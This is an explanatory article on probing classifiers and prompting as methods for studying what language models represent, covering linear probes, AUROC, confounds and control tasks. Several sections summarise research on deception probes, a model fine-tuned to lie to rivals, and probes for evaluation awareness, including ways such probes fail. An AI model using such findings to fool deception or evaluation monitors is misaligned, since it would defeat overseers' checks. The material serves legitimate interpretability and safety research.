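# Probing and prompting: two ways to find out what a language model represents

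## What a diagnostic classifier measures and what a prompt measures

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Training on very large amounts of text sets the network's numerical parameters. Researchers can't tell what it has learned about grammar or anything else by looking at these parameters, so they study it indirectly. One way is to record the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a sentence, and train a small separate model, called a diagnostic classifier or probe, to predict some property of the sentence from them. Another is to give the model a text, called a prompt, and measure its output. The two methods can give different results for the same model and sentence because they measure different things.

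In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey of what such models learn about syntax, Millière calls these two approaches probing studies and behavioural studies. He adds interventional studies, in which researchers change the model's internal numbers and observe the effect on its output.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are often whole words but sometimes fragments. In Millière's example, OpenAI's GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer below. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

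Almost all current language models use a design called the Transformer. Its layers use a mechanism called self-attention, which adds a weighted combination of other tokens' vectors to each token's vector. The activation at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" can therefore contain information about "keys". Much early work on probes used an older design, the LSTM, which processes a text one word at a time and carries a running state forward.

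After the last layer, the model turns the activation of the last token into next-token probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. Training starts from a network that predicts no better than chance, compares each prediction with the token that actually follows in the text, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Nobody labels "keys" as plural during training, so if the activations encode grammatical number, they do so as a by-product of predicting text.

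### The probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, gives the definition most useful here. Let f be the model under study, which maps an input x to an output ŷ, and let f_l(x) be its internal representation of x at layer l. A probe is a classifier g that maps this representation to a predicted property ẑ:

g : f_l(x) ↦ ẑ

To train the probe g, the researcher needs a probing dataset of inputs x, each paired with the correct value z of the property. The score depends on the probe, the probing dataset, the model and the model's training data, so an accuracy of 88% is hard to interpret without knowing all four.

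The simplest case is a linear probe for a property with two values, say singular and plural. Write h for the activation. The probe computes a weighted sum of its coordinates,

s = w · h + b

and converts s into a probability of "plural" with the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training looks for the weights w and the constant b that make the correct labels as probable as possible, while the parameters of the language model stay fixed. The weights define a direction in the space of activations: the further an activation lies along it, the more confidently the probe predicts "plural".

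A classifier with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so it should be tested on held-out data, meaning examples it wasn't trained on. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of correct predictions, but it depends on how common each label is. In one Wikipedia corpus of subjects and verbs, 68% of the subjects are singular, so a classifier that always predicts "singular" gets 68% right without using any input.

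The AUROC avoids this weakness. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two plural examples the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two singular ones 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four plural–singular pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, although a cut-off at 0.5 would classify only half of the examples correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The classifier that always predicts "singular" gives every example the same score and also gets 0.5, since a tie counts as half.

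The clearest early account of what a high probe score measures comes from work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear probes on the layers of image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. No error signal passed from the probes back into the network, so training them could not change it.

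A layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output, so it cannot add information about what is in the picture. Yet the probes did better at deeper layers. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probe's error rate on validation images fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last layer measured. The deeper layers made the existing information easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a dump of the file's raw code. Both contain the same information, but people can recognize the lion only in the photograph.

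### Where the names come from

Belinkov traces the practice to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), Adi, Kermany and colleagues did the same with vectors that represent whole sentences, and pointed out that the method works with any model that produces such vectors.

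The term "diagnostic classifier" appears in the title of a 2016 workshop paper by Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema, who extended that paper into the longer study usually cited for the method, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017). They trained a small recurrent network to solve arithmetic written out in words, such as "five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)", and wanted to know how it did so. The network might work out each bracket separately and store the intermediate results, or it might keep a running total of the whole expression. After the word "three", the result for the inner bracket is −1, while the running total is 6.

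Hupkes and her co-authors computed both sequences of values and trained linear probes to predict each from the network's states. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total but only 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket values. The researchers concluded that the network roughly follows the running-total strategy. However, the probes did poorly on expressions whose brackets nest to the right, which the strategy does not explain.

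Researchers have never settled on a vocabulary for these methods. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) lists "auxiliary task", "diagnostic classifier", "probing" and "decoding" as names for one technique. Some researchers also call prompting "probing". *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (Toshniwal, 2022) distinguishes "diagnostic probing", which uses a classifier, from "behavioral probing", which studies a model's predictions, and from "probing via prompting". In probing via prompting, the researcher puts the task into words and trains the language model further on it, so the result describes the altered model. A paper with "probing" in its title may therefore contain no classifier. It is safer to use "probe" only for the separately trained classifier and "prompt" only for the text that goes into the model.

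### One sentence, three measurements

English verbs in the present tense agree with their subject in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used this to test neural networks in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. One of their examples, now standard, is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." The subject is the plural "keys", but the noun nearest to the verb is the singular "cabinet". A noun in this position that differs in number from the subject is called an agreement attractor. Attractors matter because matching the verb to the most recent noun gives the right form in most ordinary sentences but the wrong one here. They estimate that the sequence of nouns alone is enough to choose the right verb form in about 95% of the cases in Wikipedia.

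Cut the sentence off before the verb, and there are three ways to study what a model does with "The keys to the cabinet".

The first method is to train a probe. The researcher collects many such beginnings from a corpus and labels each one singular or plural according to the verb that followed in the original, so no grammatical analysis is needed. The language model processes each beginning, the researcher records the activation at the last token in some layer, and the probe learns to predict the label from that activation. In the example, the probe has to output "plural" from the activation at a singular noun. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) ran a study of this kind on an LSTM in *Under the Hood*, and could follow when and where in the network the subject's number was present.

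A probe tests what a finished language model already contains. The main experiment of Linzen and colleagues instead tested what an LSTM can learn when it is taught grammatical number. They used labels to train the entire network, including its word vectors, to predict whether the upcoming verb was singular or plural, and it made errors in only 0.83% of cases.

Comparing probabilities requires no training labels. The researcher gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is". On this test, the LSTM language model of Linzen and colleagues had an error rate of 6.78% overall and 32.6% on a sample of sentences with one attractor. A far larger model from Google still had an error rate of 28.5% on that sample. These figures are outdated, since Millière reports that BERT, a small 2018 Transformer that fills in masked words, performed almost perfectly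 on the same task even with several attractors.

Such a direct probability measurement is closer to a probe than it looks. The model computes the score of each candidate token as a weighted sum of the coordinates of its last activation h, and then rescales the scores into probabilities. If u_are and u_is are the weights for the two verbs, and b_are and b_is their constants, then

log [P(are) / P(is)] = (u_are − u_is) · h + (b_are − b_is)

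The right-hand side has exactly the form of a linear probe, but a researcher fits a probe's weights to labels for number, while the model's weights come from training to predict text.

The remaining method is to ask the model. Linzen and colleagues had to train a network to judge grammaticality, and they made half of its training sentences ungrammatical by switching the verb between singular and plural. A researcher can now ask a language model whether "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is grammatical, and record its answer or the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". This is called a metalinguistic prompt because it asks for a judgement about language.

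Millière points out that a model asked whether a sentence is grammatical needs more than sensitivity to agreement to answer correctly. It also needs some grasp of what "grammatical" means and a way to put its sensitivity to syntax into words. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared models' answers to prompts with probabilities read directly from the models, and found the answers worse. The two matched less closely as the prompts moved further from next-word prediction.

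### Decodable, used, expressed

The three measurements correspond to three claims that are easy to confuse. Information is decodable if a probe can predict it from the model's activations on data the probe was not trained on. It is used if altering it inside the model changes the output accordingly. For example, if the model uses the grammatical number of "keys", changing it from plural to singular in the activations should shift probability from "are" to "is". Information is expressed if it shows in the output probabilities or the generated text.

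Hupkes and colleagues reasoned that if a probe predicts the values with high accuracy, the network computes them. The agreement example shows why this doesn't follow. The activation at "cabinet" may only retain information about which words came before. A probe can learn from its labels that "keys" goes with plural verbs, even if the model doesn't use that information and bases the verb on the latest noun.

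Alishahi and colleagues describe experiments by Zhang and Bowman in which probes recovered parts of speech quite accurately from LSTMs with random parameters, which had learned nothing. Zhang and Bowman attributed this to the LSTMs' states retaining the identity of nearby words. Belinkov also reports an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's representations. They found that removing a property that probes could predict accurately did not always reduce the model's performance by much.

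A model's output also may not reflect information that a probe can decode from its states. Ravfogel and colleagues (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, trained an LSTM to recover suffixes in Basque and then trained probes on its states. The probes recovered much of the information needed for the right suffix even where the LSTM had predicted a wrong one. This finding is weaker than the same result from a linear probe would be, because the probes had two hidden layers and may have computed part of the answer themselves.

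If the sentence is shortened to "The keys", with no cabinet, a model that matches the verb to the subject and a model that matches it to the latest noun will both prefer "are". On a test made up of such sentences, the output of both models reflects the number of the subject, but only the first model uses it. Attractors such as "cabinet" matter because they make it possible to tell the two models apart.

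Information that a model expresses must be linearly decodable at the last activation, but not necessarily in earlier layers. If the model reliably prefers the right verb, the equation above guarantees that a linear classifier can separate singular from plural there. But a Transformer can keep the number at "keys" and use self-attention to copy it to "cabinet" only a few layers before the output. A probe on "cabinet" in a middle layer would then find little information about number, although the model both uses and expresses it.

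In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) found that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number to get agreement right, but that nouns and verbs have separate encodings, and the information passes from noun to verb in particular layers. A probe's failure therefore applies only to the layer, position and type of classifier tested.

Finally, a model can use information and still give the wrong output. Suppose the plural "keys" raises the probability of "are" from 0.1 to 0.3, but the nearby "cabinet" keeps the probability of "is" at 0.4. Changing the number of "keys" would shift the probabilities in the right direction, but "is" would still be more probable than "are" after the plural. Even a model that gives the correct verb a higher probability may answer "no" when asked whether the sentence is grammatical. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a metalinguistic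 prompt does not prove that the model lacks the generalisation.

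## Choosing the labels, texts and activations

The choice of labels, texts and activations limits what a high probe score can mean. In the agreement example, the label was easy to choose because it came from the verb in the original sentence. A property such as truth can be labeled in several ways that agree on most examples.

### What the label records

A label can record a fact about the text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) labelled German texts by whether a person or an AI had written them. The model reads the whole text, so this information is already in its input. A high probe score then means that the activation retains the information in a form a linear classifier can use, not that the model worked anything out. Classifiers that saw only counts of words and word pairs also separated Laubrock's texts well.

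Other labels record a fact about the world, such as whether the sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is true. If the wording doesn't reveal the answer, a probe that correctly classifies sentences about cities missing from its own training data must draw on something the model learned in training. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), the source of this example, objects to treating such labels as a record of the model's knowledge. The label is based on where Bissau is, so it doesn't show whether the model classifies the sentence as false.

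The label can also be the model's own answer. As with the choice between "is" and "are", a probe for this label will almost certainly succeed at the last token of the final layer. Success there doesn't indicate whether the answer is true. Probing for this label is more useful at earlier layers, where it shows how early a classifier can predict the answer.

The label for whether an answer is correct usually matches the label for whether the model judges it correct, since models are often right. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where the two differ. Four models answered mathematics and film questions eight times each, and Lu kept one correct and one incorrect answer per question. In a separate turn, the model then judged whether its answer was correct. The models accepted some wrong answers (the paper's example is 197 for 14 ×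 14) and rejected some correct ones.

Lu computed a direction from only the correctness labels, subtracting the average activation of the incorrect answers from that of the correct ones. If this direction measured correctness, correct answers that the model rejected should score higher than incorrect answers that it approved. They scored lower in all eight tests in which Lu took the direction from one subject and applied it to the other. The direction mostly followed the model's own verdict. The request for a judgement can't explain this result, because the activations came from the end of the answer, before the model saw the request. Lu selected these cases because the correctness label and the model's verdict conflict, so they don't show how common such conflicts are.

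Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the labels come apart by design. The system prompt, which gives the model its instructions before the conversation starts, states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, using a letter code that changes on every trial. If L stands for 0 and K for 1, the labels are:

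| Label | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the flag | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Letter the game prescribes | K | L |
| Answer the model gives | depends on the model | depends on the model |

On ally trials the true value and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained to predict the truth on these trials gets the same training data as one trained to predict the prescribed answer. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

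Jayabahu tested this on a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B further trained to answer every rival falsely. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value was still linearly decodable. The first probe's low score therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels. A researcher who wants a truth probe needs training examples in which the truth and the prescribed answer differ.

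### Layer and token position

A 40-layer model processing a 100-token prompt produces 4,000 activations, and most probes use one of them or an average of several.

The layer at which a probe succeeds can help to tell a copied fact from a computed one. Because the game's prompt states the secret bit, a probe may only be finding a retained copy of it. Jayabahu wrote prompts from which the model must infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe predicted a stated bit perfectly by layer 4. For an inferred bit, it stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached a score of 1.000 only in deeper layers.

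Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best score. If they use the test data to pick the layer, they inflate the result, since the best of 40 noisy scores is usually too high. Laubrock instead compares models at a fixed depth, two thirds of the way through the network, and Lu averages the scores over all layers between 40% and 80% of the depth.

The right token to probe depends on the property. For properties of single words, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) takes the activation at the word, using its last fragment if the tokenizer has split it. For a whole prompt, the usual choice is the last token, because its activation can depend on everything before it through self-attention. In models that predict the next token, information only flows forward, so if a question comes after a text, the activations at the text's tokens can't depend on the question. A probe on those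 activations measures what the model extracts from the text before it processes the question, while a probe on the last token measures what is available when the model answers.

*Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work in which the signals of truthfulness in a model's own statements were concentrated in the exact tokens of the answer. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues drop the last five tokens of the response because they want a probe for the intention to deceive. They vary that intention by telling the model to be honest or deceptive before giving it the same factual statement. The probe then gets activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the word that makes the statement true or false.

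Counting tokens from the end is risky when comparing models. Chat models mark the start of each turn with special tokens, and Jayabahu points out that Llama uses more of them than Gemma. So the third token from the end is a different kind of token in each model.

Pooling combines several activations into one. Mean pooling averages each coordinate over the tokens. Max pooling takes each coordinate's highest value, which preserves a signal present in only a few tokens but is more sensitive to outliers. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token's activation worked best for detecting environmental topics, and max pooling worked best for social and governance topics. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that mean pooling did slightly better than the last token on the sentiment of reviews, but the difference was not statistically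 significant.

No pooling method is best everywhere, but *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) recommends fixing the rule for choosing tokens before training anything, rather than trying every method. If the rule treats the classes differently, for example by averaging over longer stretches of text for one class, a probe can separate the classes by that difference alone.

### The prompt around the text

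The activations also depend on the instructions and formatting around a text. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B with different settings. The choice of system prompt pair, with one prompt asking for honesty and the other for deception, explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' scores. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of factual statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. They got a similar result on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The small share for the layer is only weak evidence that the layer matters little, because on Gemma they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31.

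Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested whether this dependence on the prompt can change a scientific conclusion. The study examined evaluation awareness, which is whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Researchers usually measure this by taking the difference between the average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe ordinary use. They then score how well the resulting direction separates other test prompts from ordinary ones. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether this score rises or falls with model size.

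Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The tasks inside the prompts were identical down to the byte. The score was the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. On four Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, one description of a test gave three different answers, depending on its partner:

- With an agent halfway through a user's job, the score rose with the logarithm of model size (correlation +0.94).
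- With a production service answering requests from an app, there was no trend (−0.02).
- With a private everyday chat, the score fell (−0.82).

Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. The results of both earlier studies lie within this range.

Correlations over four models could easily be noise, so Noël split the test items in half and computed the trends on each half. The trends of the 36 pairs correlated at 0.776 between the halves, or an estimated 0.874 for the full set, so each pair produces much the same trend on new items. Both positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

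The directions also varied with the pair of descriptions used to compute them. Two directions from the same pair, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. Unreported details of the procedure mattered far more, and at one point a different newline character in a file changed the sign of a main result.

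The ranking of the models changes with the prompts, so more test items would not help. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison needs about nine pairs of prompts if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest, and more if they differ less. The models may still have a representation of being tested, but the study shows that one pair of prompts is not enough to compare them.

The prompt matters less when it is the same for both classes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a truth probe on plain statements and applied it to statements inside a chat template. The probe's direction still separated true statements from false ones, and only the overall level of the scores shifted. Such a shift leaves AUROC unchanged but can greatly reduce accuracy at a fixed cut-off.

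Retraining the probe for every prompt can make a stable representation look unstable. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals, retrained a probe on the ally trials of each variant, and tested whether it could identify the truth on rival trials. The AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe trained once under a reference prompt and left unchanged scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one variant, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials. Reporting both kinds of probe is therefore useful when comparing prompts or models.

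### Keeping training and test data apart

Held-out data helps only if it differs from the training data in the right way. In an agreement study, if "keys" occurs in both sets, a probe that has only learned to connect this word with "plural" will pass the test. Putting each noun in only one set prevents this.

The same applies to anything that several examples share. Laubrock's corpora contain human texts and AI versions of them, so each original stays together with everything derived from it. In a set of genuine and invented hotel reviews, Laubrock holds out whole hotels. Lu keeps all answers to a question together. Jayabahu trained a probe on prompts from two of the four queue templates and tested it on prompts from the other two, where it reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 in the deeper layers. This shows that the probe does not depend on the exact wording. But all four templates require the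 same kind of comparison, so the result does not show that the probe would recognise other inferences.

Information can also leak through the processing. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) rescales the activations using averages computed only on the training data. Natarajan and colleagues choose their best probe on examples that they don't use for evaluation. Laubrock checks the whole procedure by repeating it with the labels shuffled within each group of related texts. If a probe still beats chance after the shuffling, that suggests a mistake in the procedure.

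### Perfect accuracy from a confounded dataset

None of these splits help if every example of a class comes from the same source. The source is then a confound, because a probe can succeed by detecting the source instead of the property of interest. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a case where source and label overlapped completely.

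In one study, researchers wanted to know whether Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model, represents three kinds of reasoning differently. Deduction derives what must follow from given premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. They took 250 problems for each kind from an existing benchmark. The deduction problems are logic puzzles with a passage of text from LogiQA 2.0, and the induction problems are science questions from ARC-Challenge. For abduction, they used problems from αNLI, in which the model picks the hypothesis that best explains two observations. The LogiQA and ARC problems have four answer options, and the αNLI problems have two.

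All problems used the same instructions, and the probes were trained on the activation at the last input token. Their accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32. This looks like strong evidence for three separate representations.

However, a probe for the source dataset also reached 100%. This was inevitable, because the two sets of labels group the examples in the same way. For instance, the examples labelled "deductive" are exactly those from LogiQA. When Sahoo and colleagues kept only the datasets with four options, the probe still separated them almost perfectly, so it could use differences other than the number of options. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options got 33.3% right. This is probably an error, since such a classifier could get 66.7% by identifying every two-option problem and always guessing the same class for the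 others, which would be right half the time.

Their main test was a residual analysis. They described each problem by a list of format features f, containing its source dataset, its number of options and the length of the model's response. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, then predicted the activation h from these features. Subtracting the prediction ĥ leaves the residual,

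r = h − ĥ

which contains what the format features can't predict linearly. New probes trained on the residuals got about 33.5% right for both reasoning type and source, where chance is 33.3%. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the whole separation.

The drop to chance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the source was one of the features removed. Suppose one coordinate of the activation averages 2 for LogiQA, 5 for ARC and 11 for αNLI. The regression can predict these averages from the source alone, and after its predictions are subtracted, all three averages are close to 0. The same happens in every coordinate. When all classes have the same average activation, a logistic regression has its lowest training loss with all weights at zero, so the probe can only guess. The accuracy would therefore have fallen to about chance even if the model represented the three kinds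 of reasoning separately.

Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this in their limitations, and suggest removing only the number of options and the response length. Their data support a narrower conclusion than the one in their title. The perfect accuracy is not evidence for separate representations, but the residual analysis does not count against them.

Two further experiments don't settle the question. In the first, Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, against 33.3% by chance. In the second, they took the difference between two classes' average activations and added it to the model's activations while it worked on problems it had previously got wrong. The model then solved 40.0% of them, compared with 31.7% for random directions of the same size. Five of the 20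 random directions did at least as well, but with at most 15 problems the test could easily have missed a real effect. A better design would use problems of all three types with the same format, vocabulary and number of options.

### How to find a confound

The easiest check is to train classifiers without the model's activations, using the same labels and splits as the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this for probes that detect unsafe prompts. It turns each prompt into a list of word counts, with less weight on words that occur in most prompts (TF-IDF), and trains a logistic regression on these lists. Other versions use pairs of words, short sequences of characters, or only the length of the prompt. The strongest of these classifiers becomes the baseline. Depending on the task, it also makes sense to include the position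 of the target word or of the correct option, and sentence embeddings from another model.

If the probe relies on one of these surface features, a classifier given that feature should do about as well as the probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* therefore counts a probe as evidence about the model only as far as it outperforms both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. Noël found that word counts alone separated the two classes in the standard test set for evaluation awareness with an AUROC of 0.993. The "test" items are multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so words like "choices" distinguish them. A high probe score on that set is therefore weak evidence of evaluation awareness.

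The baseline often explains part of a probe's score. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into six levels of cognitive difficulty. Word counts predicted the level with 73% accuracy, sentence embeddings with 62% and the probe with 90%, while chance was 16.7%. The probe must have used something besides individual word counts, but this could still be a surface feature, such as word order.

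A second dataset from a different source is a harder test. If the probe relies on a confound that the new data lack, its AUROC should fall to about 0.5. If the confound goes with the opposite label in the new data, the AUROC should fall below 0.5. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a probe and a word-count classifier on synthetic conversations and tested both on other datasets. The word-count classifier did significantly worse, so vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain the probe's success.

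Whether a probe transfers to a new dataset is not conclusive evidence of what it detects. A confound present in both datasets will transfer, as the model's approval of its own answers did in Lu's experiments. A drop in performance may also mean that the model represents the property differently in the new data. When Jayabahu moved a probe from stated bits to inferred ones, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although a probe trained on the inferred bits reached 1.000. Deception probes also often fail to transfer.

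Minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the property, give the most specific answer. An example is "The city of Bokaro is in India" and the same sentence with "China". A probe that relies on length, topic or format can't distinguish them and will rank the true sentence higher only about half the time. Changing the suspected confound while keeping the property fixed also helps. In the reasoning study, one could add two wrong options to an αNLI problem. If the probe's prediction then changed from "abductive" to one of the other types, the probe would be relying on the number of options.

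Minimal pairs can have confounds of their own. "Bokaro" and "India" presumably occur together more often than "Bokaro" and "China", so a probe could pass the test by detecting which names often occur together. Laubrock's materials include negated sentences, which can reveal such a probe. "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true and "The city of Bokaro is not in India" is false, so a probe that relies on this association would rank nearly every negated pair wrongly, with an AUROC close to 0.

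## Choosing the classifier and interpreting its accuracy

Even on a dataset without confounds, a probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute a property from activations that contain little more than the words of the sentence, while a weak probe can miss a property that the model represents in a form the probe can't read. Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be, mainly because they disagree about what it should measure.

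### The main kinds of probe

Logistic regression is the linear probe described earlier. For a property with more than two values, such as part of speech, it computes one weighted sum per label and converts the sums into probabilities that add up to 1:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

Each row of the matrix A holds the weights for one label.

The difference of class means, which Lu used for correct and incorrect answers, also gives a linear probe, but it ignores how the coordinates vary together. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is y + n, where y is +1 for plural and −1 for singular and n is noise, and the second coordinate is n alone. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate, so the score is proportional to y + n. Logistic regression can recover y exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. But with few examples, this flexibility also lets it fit accidental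 patterns in the training data.

A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small neural network. With one hidden layer it computes

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

where g replaces negative numbers with zero. This step lets the output depend on combinations of coordinates. For example, an MLP can learn a label that is positive when two coordinates have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. No linear probe can do that.

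Some properties belong to pairs of words. Linguists often draw the syntax of a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet vanish", a common scheme makes "keys" depend on "vanish" and "cabinet" depend on "keys". The path from "cabinet" to "vanish" then has two steps, although the words are neighbours in the sentence. Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019 to test whether activations reflect these distances. In the notation of *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020), the probe is a single matrix B, and training looks for the B that makes

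d(i, j) = ‖Bh_i − Bh_j‖²

match the number of steps between words i and j in every training sentence. A small example shows why the distance is squared. If B sends "keys" to the point (0, 0), "vanish" to (1, 0) and "cabinet" to (0, 1), the squared distance is 1 from "keys" to each of the others and 1² + 1² = 2 between "cabinet" and "vanish", exactly as in the tree.

An algorithm that joins all the words by the shortest possible links can then recover the tree from the predicted distances, as *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) explains. The distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) determines this with Hewitt and Manning's second probe, which predicts how deep each word lies in the tree. Neither probe predicts the type of a link, such as subject or object. *Probing Syntax in Large Language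 Models* (2025) also uses an extension, the Polar Probe, that predicts both type and direction.

### Othello: a linear probe fails, then succeeds

The best-known case of a misleading failure involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small Transformer to continue lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. Each token names the tile where a player puts a disc. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet on new games its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

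Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as empty, black or white, to test whether the activations represent the board. The linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer. The best linear probe on a copy of the network with random parameters had an error rate of 26.7%, so training the network had made little difference to the linear probes' accuracy. MLP probes had a much lower error rate, 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 25.4% on the random network. The researchers concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

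In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. A linear probe for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, while their linear probe for black and white never exceeded 75.0%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same result, with accuracy rising from 90.8% to 99.5% through the layers.

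A little algebra shows why the first labels failed. Let c = +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p = +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is "mine" if c and p have the same sign, so the new label is m = c × p, and therefore c = m × p. If the network encodes m along one direction and p along another, the colour is the product of two coordinates, which an MLP can compute but a weighted sum can't.

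The accuracy of the linear probes for black and white fits this explanation. About 53% of the tiles in Li and colleagues' data are empty, so a probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time (53% + 47%/2), which is close to what those probes achieved.

Both sets of probes measured the network correctly. A linear probe can decode the ownership of the discs with high accuracy, but not their colours. The first probe's failure does not show that the network has no linear representation of the board, because a failed linear probe only rules out a linear encoding of the chosen label. Researchers rarely know in advance which labels suit the model, and Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto it. They imagine a model of physics with a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. A linear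 probe for distance would do poorly, while one for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation, would be perfect.

The MLP probes found the information under either labelling. The drawback of always using an MLP is that it can find much more than the model itself has computed.

### Control tasks and selectivity

If the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers on top of a layer of fixed word vectors. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its activation, with 45 possible tags.

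For the control task, each distinct word gets a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. If "keys" gets the tag "adverb", every occurrence of "keys" in the probe's training and test data is labelled "adverb". ELMo can't have learned these labels, because they didn't exist when it was trained. To do well, a probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorise the word's tag. It can only guess the tags of words that never occur in its training data, which limits its accuracy.

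Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first LSTM layer, Hewitt and Liang got these results, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

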